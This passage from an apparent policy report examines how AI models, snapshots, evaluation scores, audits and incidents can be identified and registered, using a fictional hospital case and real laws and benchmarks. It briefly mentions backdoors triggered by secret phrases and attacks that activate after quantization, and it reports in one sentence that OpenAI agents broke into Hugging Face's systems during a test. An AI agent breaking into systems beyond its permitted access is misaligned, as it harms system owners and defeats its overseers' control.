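The protocol can't reliably detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted books or the examples needed to plant a backdoor. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it could not check run V. Choi and colleagues presented their tests as a starting point and did not prove them secure. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both large-scale proof-of-learning and resistance to attack as unsolved. A registry could use these tests to challenge a suspicious record, but passing them would not prove that the data manifest was complete.

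### A signed chain from data to output

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) instead proposes that the developer sign a statement at each stage of the model's lifecycle. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, submitted the proposal as an individual Internet-Draft dated March 31, 2026, with a stated expiry date of October 2.

The first statement in the chain contains the Merkle root of the training data. The second contains a hash of the model's weights, a training-run identifier and a hash of the first statement. Further statements cover any quantized copy and the deployed service, and a final signature covers each output. Because each statement includes the hash of the one before it, a verifier can follow the chain from an output back to the training data.

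If every signature is valid, the chain shows what the holders of the signing keys declared and that nobody has changed the declarations since. A developer couldn't replace the data statement undetected after a lawsuit, because the new hash wouldn't match the one in the statement about the weights. The developer could also use a Merkle proof to show a court that a particular document was in the declared data.

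However, no step compares the weights with the data. Northfield could sign a Merkle root for a clean dataset and the hash of a model trained on something else, and every check would pass. The draft also has fields for whether all the data is licensed and how many documents were flagged in a screening for poisoned data, but the issuer fills these in itself. The link between data and weights therefore depends on the issuer's signed claim, although Sharif describes an "unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence" from training data to output.

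The draft's format also works better for models with a simple training history. The statement about the weights has room for only one run identifier and one data statement, but Alder 2 had seven runs and several datasets. Northfield would have to combine all its data into one statement, so the verifier could no longer see which data belonged to which stage. The run identifier would be more useful if it pointed to a full record like the one above.

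### Before, during or after training

If Northfield registers a run before it starts, a regulator with the power to intervene can ask questions or object before Northfield uses the compute. Northfield would file its planned compute, code, settings and Merkle root. If it used the seed formula and supplied the hashes of the data and the value of r, the regulator could calculate the data order in advance and later check that Northfield had followed it. Early registration also leaves a record of runs that Northfield abandons. But plans can change after registration, and the data for reinforcement learning doesn't exist at that point.

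During the run, Northfield could file a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, and an independent service could timestamp the hash. Northfield could not then substitute different checkpoints after a dispute began. A verifier could also repeat a segment of the run while the original processors were still available. The hashes alone don't show how Northfield made the checkpoints, and a developer who planned to cheat from the beginning could file hashes of false ones.

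Registration after training is the easiest option, and the only one for models that already exist. The record can include the actual compute and the finished snapshots, and a verifier can test the whole transcript. But Northfield would have had time to prepare a misleading account, and could leave out runs that failed or produced something dangerous.

The best arrangement is probably to assign the identifier before training, add checkpoint hashes during the run, and complete the record at the end. This would still miss any run that Northfield never registered. To find those, a regulator would need other evidence, such as the compute monitoring proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

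## Identifying evaluation and audit results

Each evaluation score needs its own identifier, with a record of the conditions that produced it. A score depends on the test and on how the evaluator ran it, so one snapshot can have many scores on the same benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Suppose the hospital chose Alder 2 partly because of the auditor's good result in April. The hospital couldn't determine from the model's identifier alone whether that result applied to its own tool.

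### One model, twelve scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

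The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". With both harnesses at max, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize tested six settings on each harness, and the twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, since on the Standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low".

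People soon quoted the scores without the test conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The mismatch made Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, when the like-for-like figure was about eight times. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

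Astra's two scores are both valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's features. The second approach suits OpenAI, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had promoted much the same two features in July. ARC Prize now labels both kinds of score on its leaderboard, but the label is lost when someone copies only the number.

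### When the test changes

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. FrontierMath scores from 2025 and July 2026 therefore come from different tests with the same name. In the month between the warning and the correction, anyone who looked up an old score also needed to see the warning.

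An evaluation can change substantially between major versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives each set of problems a dated name, such as `frontiermath-tier-4-2025-07-01-private`, and gives the evaluation method a separate version number. Version 1.1.0 kept the same problems but let models use ten times as many tokens, so a model that had previously run out of tokens could now finish its answer.

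Version 1.1.4 fixed errors in two problems. One error was in the grading software, so Epoch could regrade the old answers. The other was in the problem's wording, so models had to attempt the corrected version, but Epoch reran only those that had scored over 10%. Weaker models kept their earlier results, so scores on the same leaderboard could come from two wordings of that problem.

### When only the calculation changes

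A score can also change when the model and the test stay the same. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Software chooses the h and β that best fit the model's recorded successes and failures. The same curve gives the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.5, it is only 45 minutes.

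Until March 3, 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalised large values of β. This made the curves too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, even though no model had attempted a new task.

Other reasonable choices can change the result even more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap comes from a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well. Better performance can also lower the horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

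In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists 1.1 as the current version, so the label alone doesn't show whether a figure dates from before or after the March correction. METR does publish its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

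### Runs, scores and reports

A registry could handle these corrections by giving separate identifiers to the run, the score and the report. The run is the set of attempts, with everything the model produced. The score is a number that particular code calculates from the run. The report contains the evaluator's conclusions. METR's correction and Epoch's repair of its grading software would have created new scores for existing runs, while Epoch's reworded problem required new runs. The registry would keep each old score's record and link it to the replacement, because people may already have cited the old score.

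Suppose the auditor tested Alder 2 on 500 fictional patient files and checked whether each discharge summary listed every drug allergy. The record for that score could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score identifier | `ai:51/s5m8e2ya` |
| Run identifier | `ai:51/n9b4u7gk` |
| Result | 490 of 500 summaries complete (98%) |
| Model | `ai:50/k4v9t2mx`, according to Northfield |
| Access | Northfield's API, under the name `alder-2` |
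| Safeguards | Northfield's input and output filters, both on |
| Test | Version 2.3, with a hash of the 500 files |
| Scoring code | Exact commit |
| Prompt and tools | Hash of the prompt; no tools |
| Settings | Sampling settings; limit of 4,000 tokens per answer |
| Attempts | One per file; up to ten retries after a network error |
| Evaluator and dates | The auditor, with its LEI; April 8 to 10, 2026 |
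| Raw logs | Hash; the auditor keeps the logs |

The record needs the words "according to Northfield" because the auditor used an API and never saw the weights. Without those words, it would present Northfield's claim as something the auditor had checked. The record also needs both the alias, `alder-2`, and the snapshot's identifier, because the alias moved to a newer snapshot in June.

The number of attempts can change a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through OpenAI's web app and one through its API. Each run solved 13% of the problems, but not all the same ones. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives 17%.

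Failed requests can also affect a score. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on 48 private problems, network errors and timeouts affected eight of them, and Epoch generally had to count such problems as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, which is unlikely, it would have scored 19%. Epoch discloses the eight errors beside the score and gives the run an identifier, so readers can judge the result for themselves.

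Raw logs are the best evidence for a score, but publishing them would reveal the test questions, which developers could then train on. Epoch offers readers its logs for the public problems. For private tests, the evaluator could publish a hash of the logs and show the logs to a regulator if someone disputes the score.

### Shared formats for results

Evaluators rarely record all of this in the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes results scattered across leaderboards, papers, blog posts and software logs in incompatible formats. It also reports that different evaluation software can produce different scores for nominally identical tests. It introduces a shared format and a public collection of results, and presents both as the first of their kind. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched the project in February 2026.

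EvalEval Coalition's *every_eval_ever* project gives each results file a random identifier (a UUID), and contributors put the file in a folder named after the leaderboard, the developer and the model. Entries in the coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* also have an evaluation ID and a version number for the format. One entry records that Arcadia Impact, as a third party, tested `grok-2-1212` on the GAIA benchmark with version 0.3.87 of the evaluation software Inspect, and that the model's accuracy was about 3.8%.

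UUIDs distinguish one set of results from another, and most published scores have no identifier that does this. But a UUID doesn't show which model produced the results, and two people who submit the same result could create two UUIDs for it.

The format is still developing. Comments in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* note that version 0.2.2 has no way to mark a score that combines a whole suite of tests and assumes a single model. The coalition plans to support systems with several models, which the hospital would need if its tool used one model to read patient files and another to write summaries.

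EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can display a score on a model's page with a link back to the full record. Cross-posting is probably the most useful part of the project for ordinary readers, who are more likely to visit a model's page than to search a database of evaluations.

### Measurements, opinions, certificates and compliance findings

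People often use "audit result" for four kinds of statement that a registry should keep apart.

A measurement records what happened in a particular test, such as 490 complete summaries out of 500. It doesn't expire when Northfield replaces the model, because the March snapshot still got that score in April. It needs correcting only if somebody finds an error in the test or the calculation.

An audit opinion is a professional judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, an auditor might conclude that Alder 2 is reliable enough to draft summaries that a doctor will check. Another competent auditor could disagree based on the same evidence, so the record must name the person or firm responsible for the opinion and the criteria they used.

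A certificate states that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a limited period. Its record needs the standard's version and an expiry date. It also needs a current status, because the issuer may withdraw the certificate.

A compliance finding is a judgment about whether somebody has met a legal requirement, so its record needs to include the law and the body that made the finding. An auditor's opinion about compliance may not be conclusive. Under the Illinois law described below, for example, an independent auditor reports on compliance, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

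Unless the result is a bare measurement, the registry also needs to record what the audit covered, what it left out, and what evidence the auditor saw. If an auditor read Northfield's safety policy but tested no model, the record should not imply that they tested one. It should also disclose who paid and any other conflicts of interest. Epoch, for example, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and that xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation. OpenAI also had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among those 20, which is some reassurance that the model hadn't just seen the answers.

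Corrections to an audit report belong in the same record as the report. Otherwise, an auditor could publish a correction on a separate page that few readers of the report would find.

### What Illinois and California require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

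The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act, not whether a particular model is safe. The report must cover deviations from the rules, the developer's internal controls, the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must also list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

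The Act does not require the audit to have an identifier, or the report to list the models covered or give an expiry date. It also doesn't require any procedure for correcting the report. Developers must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years, but the Act doesn't say which model. They publish only a summary and a redacted copy. A registry would need separate hashes for the full and redacted versions, since a reader with the public copy couldn't reproduce the hash of the full one.

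California must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and give each auditor a unique registration number, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered people may not sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors must show their number in their advertising and give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The law's official digest does not mention a separate number for each audit.

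That gap would be easy to fill, because the auditor's registration number could serve as a prefix. An auditor with the number 0147 could name its reports `0147/1`, `0147/2` and so on, preceded by a label for the state. California would only have to require auditors to print the identifier on each report.

On the same day, California's governor signed SB 813. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. These assessments need a model identifier even more than the Illinois audits do, because they can evaluate the model itself.

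### Whether the audit covers Quayside's copy

The April audit does not automatically cover Quayside's 4-bit copy. The auditor tested different weights, behind Northfield's filters, on Northfield's service. But it would be wasteful to ignore the audit completely, because some of its findings may still hold. The answer depends on the finding:

| Finding in April | Does it carry over to Quayside? | What Quayside would need |
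|---|---|---|
| Northfield documented the sources of its training data | Yes, for the original training | Proof of descent, and details of any data used in quantization |
| 98% of summaries listed every allergy | Only after a comparison | The same test on both versions |
| The service blocks harmful requests | No, because the filters differ | A test of Quayside's own service |
| Northfield responds quickly to fault reports | No, because it is a finding about a company | An audit of Quayside |

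For the allergy finding, the auditor could run Quayside's copy on the same 500 files and compare the answers one by one. Let b be the number of files on which only the copy fails, c the number on which only the original fails, and n the total. The copy's failure rate is higher by (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of roughly

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the copy gets right 4 of the 10 files that the original got wrong, but fails on 14 others. It then fails on 20 files, so the number of summaries with a missing allergy doubles and the score drops from 98% to 96%. The failure rate rises by (14 − 4)/500, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.65 points, so the true increase is probably between 0.35 and 3.65 points. If the auditor had decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 1 point, the April result would not carry over.

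If each version had failed on three files that the other got right, the estimated increase would be zero, with a margin of 0.96 points, so the copy would just meet the limit. With so few disagreements, the formula is only approximate, and a careful auditor would use more files.

A comparison like this works for common errors but not rare ones. If neither version does something dangerous in 500 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The comparison would also be unlikely to expose a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Some attacks take effect only after quantization, so Quayside's copy should have its own adversarial tests for the most serious risks, even if someone has reproduced it exactly from the original.

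If Quayside had served Northfield's original 16-bit files, a much smaller check might have been enough. Quayside could have confirmed the file hashes and rerun a sample of the April test, though it would still have needed to test its own filters. Epoch did a similar check when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks instead of the developer's own service. It first ran the model on public benchmarks and found that it performed equally well on both services.

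The closest legal rule is again in Illinois, where a developer must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The rule wouldn't help much with Quayside, which probably isn't a frontier developer under the Act because it only converted a model another company had trained.

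The auditor should publish any comparison as a new result for Quayside's copy, `ai:51/r7d3wq8n`, with a link to the April score. Adding the copy to the old report would make it look as though the auditor had tested both versions in April. The hospital would still need to test its finished tool, because its software could drop an allergy from the patient file before the file reaches the model.

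## What government registries record

New York, the European Union and China all require some AI developers to register, but none of their registries reliably identifies a snapshot. New York records companies, the EU mainly records systems sold for particular uses, and China records algorithms and AI services. An entry for Alder 2 or its developer might show the hospital's investigator who was responsible for the model, but not which weights the hospital's tool was using.

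### A proposal for national model registries

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield propose that each national government keep a confidential database of the most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, through an API or by releasing the weights. A model would qualify if it met any one of four conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
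- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when it runs.
- Its developer used at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make such work easier.

These numbers are examples, which McKernon and colleagues chose so that no model deployed before January 2024 would qualify.

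Developers would give their legal name and contact details, and a unique name, status and release date for each version of a model. They would also report the model's size, training compute, data, general architecture, hardware and security, and describe its uses and how they monitor it after release. They would submit the results of any evaluations they had run, but they wouldn't have to run particular tests or get the registry's approval to sell a model. They would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

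To limit paperwork, related versions of a model could share one entry as a family, much as the US drug regulator accepts one application for several strengths of the same medicine. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's most capable version by a set margin, such as 20% more training compute. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name. The developer would have to register a new family for any model deployed more than two years after the existing family's first registration.

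The 20% rule has a loophole if the registry compares each version with the one before it. A developer could release a version every four months, each with 15% more compute than the last. None would need a full submission, but the fifth new version would use twice the compute of the original (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). The registry should instead compare each version with the last one that had a full entry.

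The public would see very little of this information. Each registered model would have a unique identifier, and anyone could look up whether a model was registered. Businesses would have to check this before using a model that met the thresholds, and could be fined for using an unregistered one. McKernon and colleagues also propose fining developers, but they expect the loss of customers to be the stronger incentive.

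The check on customers is the best part of the proposal because it would give developers a commercial reason to have an identifier. But the check would cover only the model's name, so if Quayside served an unregistered model under the name Alder 2, the customer would still pass.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that registration would burden developers and slow their work. McKernon and colleagues reply that the registry would mostly require information developers already have. They reject unconditional quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, because these would put constant pressure on developers and probably add little. Their reply is reasonable for large companies but less convincing for smaller ones, which may come under the rules as training gets cheaper.

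Developers also worry about trade secrets, because a registry would hold details of how competing companies train their models, where their computers are, and what dangerous things their models can do. McKernon and colleagues would restrict access to approved officials, keep the work inside government rather than give it to contractors, and collect only what the registry needs. The last measure is probably the most useful, because even a confidential database is a single target for thieves, and collecting less limits what they could steal.

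Thresholds can miss capable models, particularly as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 two years earlier. McKernon and colleagues use several thresholds for this reason, and want governments to revise them continually and eventually rely on tests of what models can do. New York has written 10^26 into its statute, so changing the number would take a new law.

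Some critics may see a registry as the first step towards heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny that this is the aim, but they list licensing, tiered access and mandatory off switches among the policies a registry could support. The concern is therefore fair, although a government could license models without first having a registry.

The proposal's biggest gap is that it covers only publicly released models. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, but think that registering models during development would demand too much of governments for now. That compromise looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of those agents were instances of an unreleased internal research model.

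### New York registers companies

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026. Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. These are companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

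The registration clause in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to give its name and every name it trades under, its main address and its New York offices, its major owners, and three contacts. The Act doesn't require a list of models, nor does it require DIGIT to assign the company a number, but DIGIT must publish the names of registered companies.

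A developer has to renew its statement every two years, after a material change, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But a statement with only the required details doesn't name any models, so DIGIT could not tell from it that a transfer had made a renewal due.

Incident reports have a similar gap. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer would normally name the model in the description, but is not required to say which snapshot was running. The incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and DIGIT's yearly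 report, due from 2028, will give only anonymised totals.

Large developers also have to send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends. These summaries may describe models with no public name, which makes it hard to match summaries from one quarter to the next.

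DIGIT could fix most of this without new legislation, because the Act lets it decide what else a disclosure statement must contain. It could ask for each company's LEI and a list of its models, with an identifier and a manifest hash for each deployed snapshot. A company that files false information can be fined $1,000 a day until it corrects the record, so developers would have a reason to keep the list accurate.

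### The EU's two lists

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for finished systems and for the general-purpose models inside them.

Companies must enter many high-risk systems in a public database before putting them on the market. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, describes the database as a fairly light form of tracking, mainly useful as a contact directory. *AICat* lists its naming fields as the trade name and an additional reference, and neither has to identify the model inside the system.

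The Act requires a provider that tests certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release to register the test under an EU-wide unique identification number. Lawmakers could have required the same for finished systems, which would have made those systems much easier to cite in an audit or incident report.

The database also leaves out AI that the Act counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. The Act requires registration only for a list of uses, such as hiring and education. If the hospital's discharge tool counted as a medical device, the investigator might not find it in the database. Entries for law enforcement and migration are not open to the public.

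Many entries are probably still to come, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

A separate procedure for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of New York's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before the final snapshot exists. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the Act doesn't require it to number them or record their hashes.

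### China registers algorithms and services

China began registering recommendation algorithms under rules announced in 2021 and later extended registration to software that generates text, images, sound or video. The rules apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of recommendation services must file their name, the service's field of use and a self-assessment report on their algorithm within ten working days of launch.

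China issues public numbers for what it registers, while New York and the EU do not. The 2021 rules require providers to display their filing number prominently on their website or app, with a link to the public entry. Generative AI services also have filing numbers. An investigator who found a filing number could use it to look up the provider and the service without knowing the company's name.

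But the filing number is assigned to an algorithm or service, which can change while the number stays the same. Providers have to update the filing when the registered details change, but not every new snapshot gets its own number. The public entry is only a summary, so an authority in another country would have to ask China or the provider for the rest.

### The registries compared

Some cities register the algorithmic tools their own agencies use. New York City has done so since a 2019 mayoral order, and Amsterdam and Helsinki have similar registers. New York City's entries originally listed the agency and the tool's name, start date, purpose and general function. The city later added details such as the type of model and its training data. These registers help residents find out where their city uses algorithms, but they don't cover private companies.

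| Registry | What it registers | Public number | Identifies a snapshot | What another authority can look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Companies | Not required by the Act | No | A list of company names |
| EU high-risk database | Systems for listed uses | Not required for finished systems | Only if the provider's reference does | Most entries |
| EU systemic-risk notices | Models | Not required by the Act | No | A list of models |
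| China | Algorithms and AI services | Yes | No | A public summary |
| New York City | Tools used by city agencies | Not among the original fields | No | Published entries |
| *AI Model Registries* (proposal) | Model families and versions | Yes | By version name | Whether a model is registered |

A company register is the easiest to maintain, because companies change less often than models. It is enough for a regulator to know whom to call, but connecting an audit with an incident also requires the model's version.

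### Publishing is not registering

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the same kinds of companies as the RAISE Act but has no register. Developers publish reports on their own websites. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

A transparency report accompanies a new model and gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The required fields don't include a snapshot identifier or a hash, so the release date is the closest thing to a version number.

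These reports can give the public far more information about a model than New York's list of companies does. But each one is on a different website controlled by the developer, under whatever name the developer chose. If Northfield renamed Alder 2 or replaced its website, a reader could lose track of the report. A registry could prevent this by giving each report an identifier and keeping a copy, and developers would not have to write anything new.

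The US federal government has no compulsory register of models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The federal review of June 2026 is voluntary, so it can't produce a complete list.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

Registration and reporting rules both need a test for when a changed model counts as a new one. New York and California require a new transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. New York's Act doesn't define the phrase. As in Illinois, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

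Developers that write their own test for substantial modifications can use their technical knowledge of each change, but two companies could treat the same change differently. Developers also have a reason to write a loose test, because New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a vague commitment is harder to break. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they may have no written test.

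The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, use compute instead. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

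Northfield used 120 units of compute on Alder 2, so another company would have to use more than 40 to cross this threshold. Quayside's quantization would use a tiny fraction of that. The test's weakness is that a change using little compute can matter more than one using a lot. Northfield's reinforcement learning used only six units, and another company could use a similar amount to undo Alder 2's safety training without becoming the model's provider under the guidelines.

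The guidelines treat a developer's own changes differently. They count everything Northfield builds from the same large initial training run as one model. The March and June snapshots of Alder 2 could therefore be a single model in EU law, even if they answer the same question differently.

Compute also determines whether a model is covered. New York counts the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training. If one unit were 10^24 operations, Alder 2's first run would use 6 × 10^25, below the threshold, but its total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above it.

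A registry should give every new snapshot its own identifier, rather than use any of these legal tests to decide when to issue one. If it used the tests, two developers with different ideas of "substantial" would number their models differently, and nobody outside could compare them. The law can still determine which snapshots need a new report.

### Sharing reports between states

Large developers will soon have to report to several states. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

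This should be easier than building a new system. New York's law already lets DIGIT share incident reports and internal risk summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, taking into account the severity of the incident and any risk to trade secrets or security. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, so its staff may already know how to use such a platform. The two states' rules are compatible enough for the reports to be useful elsewhere. The rules share a definition of catastrophic risk, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes their "overwhelming convergence".

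Confidentiality is a harder problem. New York exempts the reports from its own freedom of information law, but that exemption doesn't by itself bind another state that receives a copy. Sharing also lets more people see the most sensitive reports, and developers have the same worry about a central registry. States would need to agree on access before they sent anything, and some reports should probably stay in New York.

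A secure channel also only moves documents between offices. Suppose Northfield reports an incident to New York after three days and to California after two weeks. It may have learned more between the two reports, so the descriptions could differ enough to look like separate incidents. If New York counted four incidents in a year and California counted three, the number of distinct incidents could be anywhere from four to seven.

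Common identifiers would solve this. The first state to receive a report could give the incident a number, which Northfield would have to quote in every later report about it. Each report would also include Northfield's LEI and the identifier of the snapshot involved. If two of California's three incidents had the same numbers as two of New York's four, officials would know there had been five incidents in total.

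Registries could also include unreleased models. Northfield could register an internal snapshot under an opaque identifier, with a public record naming only the company or no public record at all. States could then tell that two reports concerned the same model without learning its name or how it worked, but they would still depend on Northfield to report the right identifier.

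## Attributing outputs and incidents to a model

Attribution means establishing which model, and which responsible party, produced an output or action. Northfield can put the right identifier in an incident report only after somebody has done this. In the case of the missing drug allergy, nobody has yet shown that Quayside's 4-bit files produced the faulty discharge summary.

### What attribution requires

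| Requirement | In the Alder case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A unique name at the right level | `ai:51/r7d3wq8n` for the 4-bit copy, and a number for the session | "Alder 2" could mean several models |
| A binding to the event | Evidence that this copy wrote this summary | The investigator has a model and a summary but no link between them |
| A link to a legal person | Quayside's LEI | There is nobody to question |
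| Protection against alteration | A signature on the summary | Either company could edit its logs after the complaint |
| Retained history | Logs and registry records from the day of the summary | `alder-2` leads to a newer snapshot |
| Outside verification | A check that doesn't depend on Quayside's word | The suspect supplies the evidence |
| Limits on access to personal data | Patient details stay with the hospital | Investigating one error exposes other patients |

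The right level of identifier depends on what went wrong. If quantization caused the error, the investigator needs to identify the weight file. If the hospital's software cut the allergy out of the patient's notes before sending them, the identity of the deployed system matters more, and the weights may have played no part in the error. If an earlier message in the same session caused the error, only the session's record will show it.

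Retaining history makes it harder to protect privacy. To reproduce the error, an investigator needs the exact text that the model received, which is a patient's medical record. The hospital could keep the text and let Quayside keep only a hash of it. If the hospital later produced the text, Quayside could confirm that it matched the hash without having stored anyone's medical details.

### Technical attribution and legal responsibility

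*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the link to a legal person "identity binding". This involves checking who somebody is and connecting that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares it to car registration. Police can trace a licence plate to the registered owner, but the owner may not have been driving, and the driver may not have been at fault.

The same gap exists for AI. Even if an investigator proves that Quayside's copy left out the allergy, a court might still have to decide whether Quayside converted the model carelessly, whether the hospital should have tested it, and whether a doctor should have caught the mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* makes a similar point about companies, where the employee who used an agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company itself could each bear some responsibility.

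A court could also hold the hospital responsible to the patient without learning which model wrote the summary. Identifying the model would matter more afterwards, when the hospital tried to recover its losses from Quayside, or when a regulator wanted to find other hospitals that used the same files.

A trusted intermediary could keep the responsible person's name private and release it on legal grounds, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. This still reduces anonymity, which could discourage whistleblowers, and someone could steal the intermediary's records. For these reasons, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* does not recommend identity binding for every use of an agent.

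### IDs for systems and instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance, or session, of an AI system. The ID would consist of an identifier and a set of attributes, or links to those attributes. In their simplest version, the identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, separated by a colon.

An attribute is any information that might help somebody decide how to deal with the instance. It could describe the instance's behaviour (such as earlier incidents), its properties (test results), its context (the operator's standing instructions) or its relationships (other instances it has launched). Some attributes would be visible only to certain parties. For example, a shop might learn that an agent had passed a security test, while only government authorities could see who was using it.

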